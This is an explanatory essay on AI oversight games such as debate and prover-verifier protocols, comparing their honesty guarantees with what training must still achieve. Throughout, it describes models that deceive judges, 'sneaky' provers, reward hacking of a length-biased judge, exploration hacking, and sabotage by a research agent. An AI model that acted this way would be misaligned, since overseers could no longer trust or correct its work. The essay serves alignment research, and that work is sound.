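# What game-theoretic guarantees of AI oversight protocols promise, and what training still has to supply

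## Oversight games and the separate claims made for them

An oversight protocol is a set of rules for using AI systems to help a weaker judge evaluate or reward an AI's output. The judge may be a person, a fixed program or a smaller AI model. In debate, the best-known protocol, two AI systems argue against each other and the judge picks a winner. In a prover-verifier game, an AI system called the prover tries to convince a judge called the verifier that a claim is true. Computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, honest players do well in both kinds of game. AI developers would also like to produce honest models by training them to play these games.

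### Why a judge needs help

Developers train language models partly by reward. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A program can score sums or code that comes with tests, but many other tasks have no such program. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent assigned a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. The paper could look normal, and to find out what happened, an expert would have to go back through a long series of choices, most of them defensible on their own.

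*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output also threatens to overwhelm human reviewers, long before its content exceeds expert understanding. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for human approval optimises its work to look right to the people judging it, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people miss.

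Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't keep its work checkable either. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model this way on grade-school maths problems. The model became good at the problems, but contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether its solutions were correct.

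### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic design. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction along the lines of "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". Each debater is rewarded for winning, so training pushes it towards whatever makes winning more likely. Once the system is in use, people can skip the debate and take the answer.

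"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

The judge in this example never hears about the beaches, the Alaskan summer or Hawaii. A debate follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, so it is short enough for a person to read, but the verdict depends heavily on how well the debaters argue. If Bob had not thought of expedited passports, Alaska would have won, and the judge would have been wrong even though neither debater lied.

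Judges make their own errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, before and after they read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so the judges still got more than four in ten wrong after the debate. The starting figure was low partly because the experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Weaker AI models acting as judges did better after a debate in some set-ups and worse in others.

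*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Google DeepMind in which a single model played both sides of a debate on maths problems. As Alice, the model writes a solution. As Bob, it critiques that solution without having to offer its own answer. A weaker model, which the training leaves unchanged, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers, but in the debate runs they used them only for measurement.

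### The vocabulary of games

In game theory the debaters are *players*, and a player's *payoff* is the quantity it tries to maximize, here its chance of winning or its share of the votes. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what the player does in every situation the game could reach. Bob's strategy in the holiday debate includes what he said about Bali and fast passports, as well as what he would have said if Alice had opened with Hawaii or attacked Bali's weather.

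A *best response* to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that does at least as well against it as any other would. A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is the other's loss. In the DeepMind run, the rewards are r and 1 − r, which add up to one, but subtracting a half from each gives a zero-sum game with the same best responses.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. For two players, write u_A(a, b) and u_B(a, b) for the payoffs when Alice uses strategy a and Bob uses strategy b. The pair (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

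u_A(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_A(a, b\*) for every a, and u_B(a\*, b\*) ≥ u_B(a\*, b) for every b.

A game may have several such pairs, some with honest players and some without, and the two inequalities don't describe how players would arrive at one.

Training has to bring the models to an equilibrium. In *self-play*, a model plays against itself or copies of itself and learns from the results. In *gradient training*, the algorithm computes which small change to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would have raised the reward in the latest batch of games, and makes that change. Each step improves play against the current opponent, but the opponent is changing too. The process may settle at a Nash equilibrium, cycle through strategies without settling, or stall at a point where no small change helps either player although a large one would.

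### Prover-verifier games

The original prover-verifier game comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In a yes-or-no problem, a single prover always argues for "yes", whatever the truth, while the verifier's payoff depends on getting the answer right. Their incentives align when the true answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no", so the game as a whole is not zero-sum.

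In one of the test tasks, a small image contains a plus sign that is either red or blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so the prover sends it a location. When there is a blue plus, the prover learns to point to it. When there isn't, the prover points to whichever patch looks most like one, and a well-trained verifier checks that patch and outputs that there is no blue plus.

The verifier in this game is a neural network that learns, alongside the prover, what to accept as proof, whereas the judge in the DeepMind debate run stays fixed. A learning verifier is more flexible, but training it requires knowing which answers are right, and nobody knows that for the hardest oversight problems. Kirchner and colleagues therefore used maths problems with known answers. Their prover is one language model with two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct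 and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Between rounds, the researchers retrain the verifier on solutions from both roles. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a later variant in which a separate model solves the problems and "translators", one faithful and one sneaky, turn its answers into proofs for the verifier.

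The goal of these games is *completeness and soundness*, meaning that true claims can be defended successfully and false claims can be defeated. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their game, a verifier and prover have both properties exactly when they form a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. They acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and they train for an approximate, local one.

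### The hopes of 2018

Irving and colleagues were careful about the same gap from the start. Their proposal rests on what they call the central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical matter, which could be true for some judges and questions and false for others. If it is true, they write, one can hope for a few other things:

- In all Nash equilibria of the game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for whatever the other has missed.
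- Some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find approximate Nash equilibria, and training is stable around them.
- At equilibrium the debaters are roughly as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

These three claims are separate because they depend on different things. Whether lies are hard to sustain depends on the judge and the subject matter. Whether every equilibrium is honest also depends on the rules and payoffs, and a single dishonest equilibrium would make this claim false. Whether gradient descent finds an equilibrium and stays near it depends on the learning algorithm, and it could fail to do so even in a game with perfect incentives.

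The paper's one theorem shows that, with optimal play, debate before a judge of modest computing power can settle any problem in the very large class PSPACE. The theorem assumes optimal play, so it gives no reason to expect that training will produce it.

In the paper's experiment, two debaters argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. One debater had to be honest and the other had to lie. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The result is decent evidence that strong play favours honesty with this particular judge. It doesn't show where gradient training would have ended up, because the debaters weren't trained; a search algorithm with full access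 to the judge picked their moves.

"AI safety via debate" bases its hope for training on an analogy with self-play, which had produced superhuman players of Go and chess. The paper reports no known theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and it describes a way it might not. Both debaters could learn to be honest, and learn to expose lies along the way. With no lies left to expose, they would lose that skill, and one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. Training could therefore stop on a model that lies, even if honesty were the game's only equilibrium. Using a pool of opponents saved from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles, but isn't guaranteed to.

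No practical system will play optimally, so we also need to know how systems behave near an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near an equilibrium would sometimes overlook arguments but would not try to mislead. They called this hope "far from a solid argument" and treated whether training can get near an equilibrium at all as a separate question.

### Two claims in one safety case

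*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division more formally. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The sketch, written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It has four main claims.

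| Claim | Support it would need | Gaps the authors admit |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | Proof that efficient equilibrium players exist; signs that training has levelled off; evidence that the model left no high-reward strategies untried | No robust method yet for getting that last kind of evidence |
| In such equilibria the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases | Proof that the debate matches a much more exhaustive process; evidence that this process and its judges are mostly right | Systematic human error; no evidence yet that small errors stay small |
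| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training during deployment | Fails where a few errors can do great harm |
| That error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Analysis of what an agent in an isolated data centre could do | Subtle sabotage spread over a long time |

"Global" in the top row means that neither player could do better by switching to any other policy, where a policy is what a model's weights make it do across all debates. Training that has levelled off is at best a sign of a local equilibrium, which neither player can improve on with small changes to its policy. To get from local to global, Buhl and colleagues cite algorithms that quickly solve games small enough to write out as a table, but they call this weak evidence because debate is not such a game. They think the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so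 that training never reinforces them, though they describe this view as mostly a hunch. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

The claim that equilibrium debate makes few errors needs a different kind of evidence, which doesn't concern gradient descent. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that equilibrium debate gives nearly the same results as a process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. They also want reasons to think that this process is usually right. Tests of human judges would help assess this, as would a study of whether the rules let a debater use one word in two senses.

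Either claim can fail while the other holds. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic's output grow until it won on almost every prompt, because the judge was biased towards long text. Training was making the critic very good at a game that rewarded the wrong thing. In the 2018 cycle of forgetting and lying, the game is sound but training never converges. Buhl and colleagues do not think their argument is strong with current techniques, in large part because evidence about training is missing.

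Theorists have mostly studied the game rather than the training. Li and colleagues present a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, whereas its predecessor offered only a Stackelberg guarantee. They add that training for the stronger kind of equilibrium is more stable in practice, but this claim needs separate evidence from training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work has largely ignored debate's role as a training protocol and has analysed the game for a judge whose standards the debaters already know. They point out that there may be a winning strategy that the learner cannot find.

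Two questions apply to each of these protocols. The first is what its theorem guarantees to an honest player, against which opponents and under which assumptions. The second is what reason there is to expect training to end at, or even near, the strategies the theorem describes.

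## Honest equilibrium, guaranteed win, dominant strategy: how the guarantees differ

A theorist who wants to show that honesty does well in an oversight game could prove any of four different claims: that honesty is part of some equilibrium, that it secures a good result against any opponent, that it is the best reply to any opponent, or that it appears in every equilibrium. A summary might describe any of these as "honesty wins", but they differ greatly in how much they leave for training to do. A small invented game shows the differences.

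An answerer gives an honest or a dishonest answer to a question. A critic is either careful, checking the answer and reporting any flaw, or lazy, letting the answer pass. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. A judge then declares one of them the winner. The table gives the answerer's chance of winning.

| | Careful critic | Lazy critic |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answerer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dishonest answerer | 0.1 | 1 |

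The critic wins whenever the answerer loses, so the game is zero-sum. An honest answerer loses one debate in ten, whether the critic is careful or lazy, because the judge sometimes makes mistakes. A dishonest answerer usually loses to a careful critic, but a lazy critic says nothing, and the judge cannot spot the lie without help. Both players may also randomize. For example, the critic may be careful in half of all debates.

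### The four claims

Write u(a, b) for the answerer's chance of winning when it uses strategy a and the critic uses strategy b, and write h for the honest strategy. Honesty belongs to *some equilibrium* if there is at least one critic strategy b\* such that

u(h, b\*) ≥ u(a, b\*) for every a, and u(h, b\*) ≤ u(h, b) for every b.

The second inequality applies to the critic, who wants u to be small. In the example, honesty and careful criticism form such a pair. An answerer who switched to lying would lower u from 0.9 to 0.1, and a critic who switched to laziness would still win one debate in ten. But the answerer's inequality covers only one opponent, b\*, so it gives the answerer no reason to be honest against any other critic.

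A *guaranteed win* covers all opponents. It means that for some stated number c,

u(h, b) ≥ c for every b.

Honesty guarantees the answerer a 0.9 chance of winning here, while lying guarantees only 0.1. An answerer that lies with probability p wins 0.9 − 0.8p of its debates against a careful critic, so any amount of lying lowers the guarantee. An answerer that knows nothing about the critic and wants the highest guaranteed chance of winning should therefore be honest every time.

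Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define a successful debate protocol by what a fixed honest strategy for each side must achieve. If the claim is true, the honest strategy for defending it must persuade the verifier with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false, the honest strategy for attacking it must keep the probability of acceptance to at most s, whatever the opponent does. They require c to be above one half and s below it, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The honest side has a limited computing budget, while the dishonest side has no limit. This makes the definition demanding, and a natural way to formalise the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

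A *dominant strategy* has to pass a different test:

u(h, b) ≥ u(a, b) for every a and every b.

Honesty comes with a guarantee if its payoff reaches a fixed number against every opponent. To be dominant, it must do at least as well as every other strategy against each opponent. In the table, honesty is safe against every critic but isn't dominant, because lying wins every time against a lazy critic and honesty wins only nine times in ten.

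The critic does have a dominant strategy, which is to be careful. Against a liar, a careful critic wins 0.9 and a careless one wins 0. Against an honest answerer, both win 0.1, so the critic has no incentive to be careful.

The last claim is that *every equilibrium is honest*, meaning that a\* is an honest strategy whenever a pair (a\*, b\*) satisfies the equilibrium conditions. Kovařík and Carey (2019) adopt this standard in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, calling a debate truth-promoting if no Nash equilibrium can produce a false answer in any possible state of the world. They also define a looser version that allows errors up to a stated size, and one that limits only the average error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, likewise write that a protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the answering player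 is right on almost all questions.

The answerer-critic game meets this standard, though its equilibria differ in how often the critic is careful. If the answerer lied with any positive probability, the critic's only best response would be to always be careful, and the answerer would then do better to stop lying. So no equilibrium contains any lying, even though lying is the answerer's best reply to a critic who is never careful.

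### Which claims imply which

If honesty is a dominant strategy, it is always part of an equilibrium, because when the critic plays its best response to honesty, neither player can gain by switching strategies. A dominant honest strategy also guarantees at least as high a payoff as any other strategy. If some strategy a gets at least c against every critic strategy b, then u(h, b) ≥ u(a, b) ≥ c for every b, so the honest strategy h also gets at least c.

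A guarantee that honesty is dominant can still be a poor one. If a prejudiced judge lets honest answers win 20% of the time and dishonest ones 10%, whatever the critic does, then honesty is dominant but loses four debates in five. Training would presumably favour honesty in this game, but anyone who trusted the winner of each debate would usually trust the wrong side.

Dominance also doesn't rule out dishonest equilibria, because the definition allows ties. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, every strategy does equally well against every opponent, so honesty and lying are both dominant and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Only *strict* dominance, where honesty does better than each alternative against every opponent, ensures that all equilibria are honest.

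A strategy that guarantees a win is also dominant if the win is certain, because no other strategy can do better. If honesty wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every opponent, another strategy can do better by at most ε. Li and colleagues call honesty dominant in their protocol, reasoning that the honest player wins whatever the other side does. This is exactly right if the honest player wins with certainty, but only approximately right if it wins with very high probability. The difference may matter little to someone choosing a strategy once, but it could matter more to a training algorithm, which can follow a small advantage through many updates. In the answerer-critic game, ε is 0.1, and a liar gains the full 0.1 against a lazy critic.

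In a zero-sum game, an honest equilibrium guarantees the honest answerer a minimum payoff. The critic's equilibrium strategy b\* is its best reply to the honest answerer, and in a zero-sum game that is also the reply that hurts the answerer most, so the answerer gets at least as much against any other critic. If the game isn't zero-sum, the critic's best reply need not be the worst one for the answerer, so a different critic might leave the answerer with less.

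The reverse step also requires that the critic have a strategy that stops any answerer from getting more than the guaranteed amount. In the example, a careful critic holds honest answerers to 0.9 and liars to 0.1, so no answerer can get more than 0.9 against that critic. Honesty guarantees exactly 0.9, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. If honesty could guarantee only 0.6 in some other zero-sum game, while a misleading strategy guaranteed 0.8, honesty would still have a guarantee but would not be part of any equilibrium.

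A guarantee limits what happens in equilibrium even without that condition. An answerer who can always get 0.9 by being honest will never settle for less, so it wins at least 0.9 in every equilibrium. This is a fact about its winnings, though, and it might be earning them by lying. To conclude that it is honest, we also need to know that lies can be beaten. Suppose that for every dishonest strategy a there is some critic strategy b that holds it to at most s, where s is less than c. In a zero-sum equilibrium (a\*, b\*) with a dishonest a\*, the critic is already doing its best, so

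u(a\*, b\*) ≤ s < c ≤ u(h, b\*).

The answerer would gain by switching to honesty, so (a\*, b\*) was not an equilibrium after all. Every equilibrium must be honest.

Honesty has to be one strategy that works against all critics, but a different critic may be needed to beat each liar, just as every move in rock-paper-scissors loses to some other move but no move beats all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind in their 2025 paper. For suitable problems, the prover has one honest strategy that earns a minimum payoff against every opponent. For every strategy the prover might adopt, some opponent limits its average payoff to a ceiling, which is lower the more often the prover's answers are wrong. Their 2023 definition requires more of the opponent, which must have a single honest strategy that defeats every liar. In training, a critic could learn one method under the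 2023 definition, but under the 2025 guarantees it may have to keep adjusting to the prover it faces.

Kovařík and Carey use a toy debate to show why all equilibria should be truthful when debaters can make enough arguments. Each argument reveals one fact about the world to the judge, who then forms the right belief given the facts revealed. If the question depends on at most N facts and each debater may make N arguments, either debater can alone reveal everything relevant. The opponent cannot prevent this, so a false answer brings no advantage. With fewer arguments than relevant facts, neither debater can do this, and equilibrium answers can be wrong. The proof also assumes that the debaters know the facts and the judge reasons flawlessly.

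In a game with no equilibrium, "every equilibrium is honest" is trivially true. A game with finitely many strategies always has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomize, so in such a game "every equilibrium is honest" implies "some equilibrium is honest". The first claim doesn't imply that honesty is a dominant strategy, as the answerer-critic game shows.

### A learner with one current opponent

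In reinforcement learning, as training by reward is called, the answerer's reward comes from debates against its current critic. Suppose this critic is careful in a fraction q of debates. Honesty wins 0.9 of the time, as always. Lying wins

0.1q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q,

which is more than 0.9 whenever q is below one-ninth. With a critic who is careful in 5% of debates, for example, lying wins 95.5% of the time.

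If the answerer lies with probability p, its chance of winning is 0.9 + p(0.1 − 0.9q), so a small increase in p changes its reward in proportion to 0.1 − 0.9q. The guarantee of 0.9 still holds, but the direction of this change depends only on the current critic, through q. While q is below one-ninth, each gradient update makes the answerer slightly more likely to lie.

This is reasonable for the learner, which is moving towards the best response to the critic it faces. A safe strategy is valuable to a player who doesn't know the opponent or expects the opponent to change, but an ordinary reward signal carries no information about future critics. By lying to a lazy critic, the answerer gains 0.1 per debate but risks losing 0.8 per debate if the critic becomes careful. The rewards reflect the gain immediately and the loss only after the critic has changed.

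During the run, the answerer's win rate would climb from 0.9 towards 1. This would be a sign that the critic is failing, because a competent critic can always hold the answerer to 0.9 in this game, but someone watching could mistake it for progress. In a real debate, nobody would know the corresponding number so precisely.

The critic may also learn, since lying gives it something to catch, but the payoff table doesn't show whether it would improve soon enough. Training against a mixture of opponents would help if more than one-ninth of their criticism were careful. That requires careful critics, and getting them is much of the problem for hard questions.

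Changing the payoffs could also make honesty dominant. Suppose the judge could reject 15% of the lies that no critic challenged. Lying to a lazy critic would then win 85% of the time, and honesty would earn the answerer strictly more reward against every critic, however bad. But the judge would have to catch some lies unaided, and developers want debate for the questions where it can't. Alternatively, the judge might become so reliable with honest answers that they always win. Honesty would then tie with lying against a lazy critic, so the rewards would no longer encourage the answerer to lie, but they also wouldn't correct it if it had started lying for some other reason.

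When honest answers are unbeatable, a critic can guarantee itself nothing, because the answerer may be honest every time, so a lazy critic is as good as a careful one in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues prove a general version of this for debaters who are still learning what the judge accepts. If the aim is to minimize worst-case losses, every strategy for the responding debater is optimal, since the other side might have a correct answer and an unanswerable argument in every round. A worst-case guarantee therefore gives a developer no basis for choosing which critic to train. Dominance compares critics against each possible opponent separately, and by that comparison the careful critic is still better in the answerer-critic game.

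Something like the pull towards a weak critic has appeared in practice. *When Debate Fails* describes an attempt to train language models with the prover-estimator protocol, in which an "estimator" assigns probabilities to the prover's claims. The researchers matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the trained agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or on equilibria that conveyed no information. The resemblance to the answerer-critic game is loose, since these failures may not all have the same cause.

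### "Always a winning move"

In an online discussion of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a commenter objected that methods like debate assume their own conclusion, because they require a debater whose goal is to get to the truth. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that the idea is to design a game in which the winning move is to be honest, and that the theorems rest on assumptions about how capable the models are, not about what goals developers can give them.

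Shah then qualified the point, noting that the theorems often establish that "honesty is always a winning move" rather than "honesty is the only winning move". Shah added that what reinforcement learning finds in practice clearly differs from equilibrium behaviour.

The reply seems to answer the objection. The answerer in the answerer-critic game does not have to care about truth, and it is honest in equilibrium only because it plays to win. Shah's "always a winning move" corresponds most closely to a guaranteed win. Proving that honesty is the only winning move would also require showing that dishonest strategies can be beaten, as in the argument about s and c. But even such a theorem would not stop training from diverging from equilibrium. Honesty is already the answerer's only equilibrium strategy in the answerer-critic game, and a learner with a lazy critic would still move away from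 it.

Tests without training, like the 2018 digit experiment, cannot settle the matter either. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate with other protocols using existing models without further training, and it acknowledges this limit. Shah has noted that all the theory depends on equilibrium behaviour, "which you only get via training".

The table below sets out how much each guarantee leaves for training to do.

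| Guarantee | Meaning | Does it hold in the answerer-critic game? | What it leaves to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some equilibrium is honest | At least one equilibrium has an honest answerer | Yes | Reaching an equilibrium, and reaching an honest one if there are others |
| Guaranteed win | One honest strategy secures a stated payoff against every opponent | Yes, at 0.9 | Finding that strategy, and staying with it when lying pays better against the current opponent |
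| Dominant strategy | Honesty is a best response to every opponent | No, because of the lazy critic | Finding the honest strategy, and preferring it wherever a dishonest one ties with it |
| Every equilibrium is honest | No equilibrium has a dishonest answerer | Yes | Reaching an equilibrium, or getting close enough for honesty to carry over |

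## What the complexity theorems assume about optimal play

The first theorem about debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if an algorithm can answer any question of length n in a polynomial number of steps, meaning at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. It is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku grid, for example, may be hard to find but is quick to check. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. The algorithm may run for very long, because n bits of memory have 2ⁿ possible settings and it could pass through all of them. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

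### Why debate reaches PSPACE

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debate and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". If neither speaks, H has to answer alone, and it can handle only problems in P. If Alice alone speaks, she wins when she can find a statement x that makes H output 1. This is the definition of NP, with x as the certificate. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply. For a longer debate, the condition is

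∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". There is an opening by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is an answer by Alice, and so on until H outputs 1.

When this formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does. She opens with a statement that makes the rest of the formula true for every reply Bob could give, and she can do the same on each later turn. When the formula is false, Bob has a reply that keeps it false whatever Alice states, and he wins by finding such a reply each time. The debater on the side of the correct answer therefore always has a guaranteed win.

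The remaining step is to show that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this kind. An algorithm with S bits of memory can run for about 2^S steps before it repeats itself. Alice claims that the algorithm ends with "yes" and states what its memory contains halfway through. If her claim about the ending is false, at least one half of the run contains a mistake, and Bob chooses a half to dispute. Alice states the memory at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after about S rounds they are arguing about a single step, which H can check. Each round has the form "there is a midpoint such that, for either half, …", which is the same alternation as in the formula.

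Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE under these rules. An algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length by trying every line of play in turn and reusing the same memory. The result is therefore summarized as DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving method with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 64. The answer is 18, but Alice says 19. She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and says that there are 11 primes below 32 and 8 from 32 to 63. The first number is right and the second is one too high, so Bob disputes the upper half. Alice divides the 8 in turn, and the debate might continue like this:

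| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 48 to 55 | 2 | 1 |
| 48 to 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 48 to 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to claim that 49 is prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 7, and Bob wins. Alice could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but as long as her counts add up, a wrong total means that the count for one of the halves is also wrong. If she had said 18 at the start and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false claim to attack.

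The judge checks six additions and whether one number is prime. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, it would check 100 additions and still only one number. Checking whether a number is prime takes polynomial time. Counting the primes directly is much harder, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes time proportional to roughly the square root of the range, or about 10¹⁵ steps.

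### What the players and the judge must be able to do

Bob won because he picked the false half six times in a row. If he had disputed Alice's count of 11 primes below 32, she could have defended it honestly and won the debate with a false total. Alice could put her one mistake anywhere, so if Bob chose at random, he would find it only one time in 64, or one time in 2¹⁰⁰ in the larger debate. To play optimally, he must know the true count for every range that comes up, and an honest Alice needs the same knowledge to defend herself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can work out these counts.

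It also assumes that the judge never errs. Suppose the judge thinks that 49 is prime but is right about the other 63 numbers. Alice can then always win by claiming 19, counting 49 as prime and being honest about everything else. If Bob leads the debate to 49, the judge sides with her, and if he leads it anywhere else, she is right. If she honestly claimed 18, she would lose, because Bob could lead the debate to 49. With optimal play, the debate returns the total that the judge would reach by checking every number alone. A single misjudged case can change that total, and strong debaters will find that case.

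This is more worrying with human judges, whose mistakes aren't random. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. They suggest that judges above some threshold of quality would be good enough, but leave open whether people are above it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight protocols. Asking more people removes random mistakes but not the ones that most people share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) therefore assumes that the human judge's answers may be both noisy and systematically wrong, and requires the procedure that consults the judge to be safe anyway.

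*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. It develops proofs with a single prover instead. The 2018 theorem doesn't need a truthful debater, but it does need the debater on the correct side to play perfectly, and a weaker debater on that side could lose.

### Questioning earlier copies

The halving method also requires Alice to describe the midpoint of the computation briefly enough for the judge to read. If the full state is too long, she has to summarise it, and a vague summary can mean one thing when Bob attacks the first half and another when he attacks the second.

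Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, ran into this problem when human debaters argued about physics puzzles. In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water, but whether the tub overflows depends on the total displaced by the ice and air together, which doesn't increase. The debater could switch between using "the iceberg" to mean only the ice and using it to include the air, as needed.

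Their remedy is *cross-examination*. A debater may question a copy of its opponent, saved just after the opponent made a statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to the later attack. Suppose the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy settles on one meaning, the honest debater learns which step to attack. If it gives different answers on different occasions, the honest debater can show them to the judge.

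The same device extends the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a certificate that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. Such a certificate can be too long to write out in a debate. But if saved copies of Alice answer questions about single parts of it and cannot tell why they are being asked, she is in effect committed to the whole certificate, and the judge only has to look at the few parts in dispute.

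This stronger theorem again assumes unlimited computing power, and Barnes and colleagues suspected that their game had no equilibrium. A debater does best if its opponent learns nothing useful from questioning the debater's copies, but those copies also have to agree with one another. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it.

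They also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Optimal play can be honest even if that assumption is sometimes false, as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy. In training, however, both debaters might begin by misleading the judge. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who reliably preferred only complete honesty would not reward a debater for misleading *less*. The debaters might then be unable to reach the honest strategy through a series of small improvements.

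### A flaw that neither debater can find

Later that year, the team's experiments uncovered an obstacle that Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, considered more serious. An obfuscated argument is known to contain a flaw, but neither debater can feasibly locate it. In their simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, has any prime factors other than itself.

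Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a number, which is in fact the product of two large primes, has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater says that it does. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and the honest debater offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that there are no such factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. The honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are, and X is chosen so that either side seems about equally likely. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 ranges, at most two of which contain a factor, and the honest debater still has to guess which ones.

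In the mathematical sense, the honest debater still has a winning strategy, which is to always choose the range that contains a factor. The PSPACE theorem therefore holds for this debate. But no one knows an efficient way to find that strategy, because finding it amounts to factoring the number.

Requiring a debater who alleges a flaw to point to it would let a dishonest debater win with any argument too long to search. Accepting the allegation without a location would let a dishonest critic defeat a long, correct argument by claiming that it must be wrong somewhere. Almost every step of an obfuscated argument is right, so to tell it reliably from an honest argument, in which every step is right, a judge using spot checks would have to check so many steps that the debate would no longer save any work.

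Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes, so failing to point to a factor proves little. They worried about less obvious cases. They reported that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

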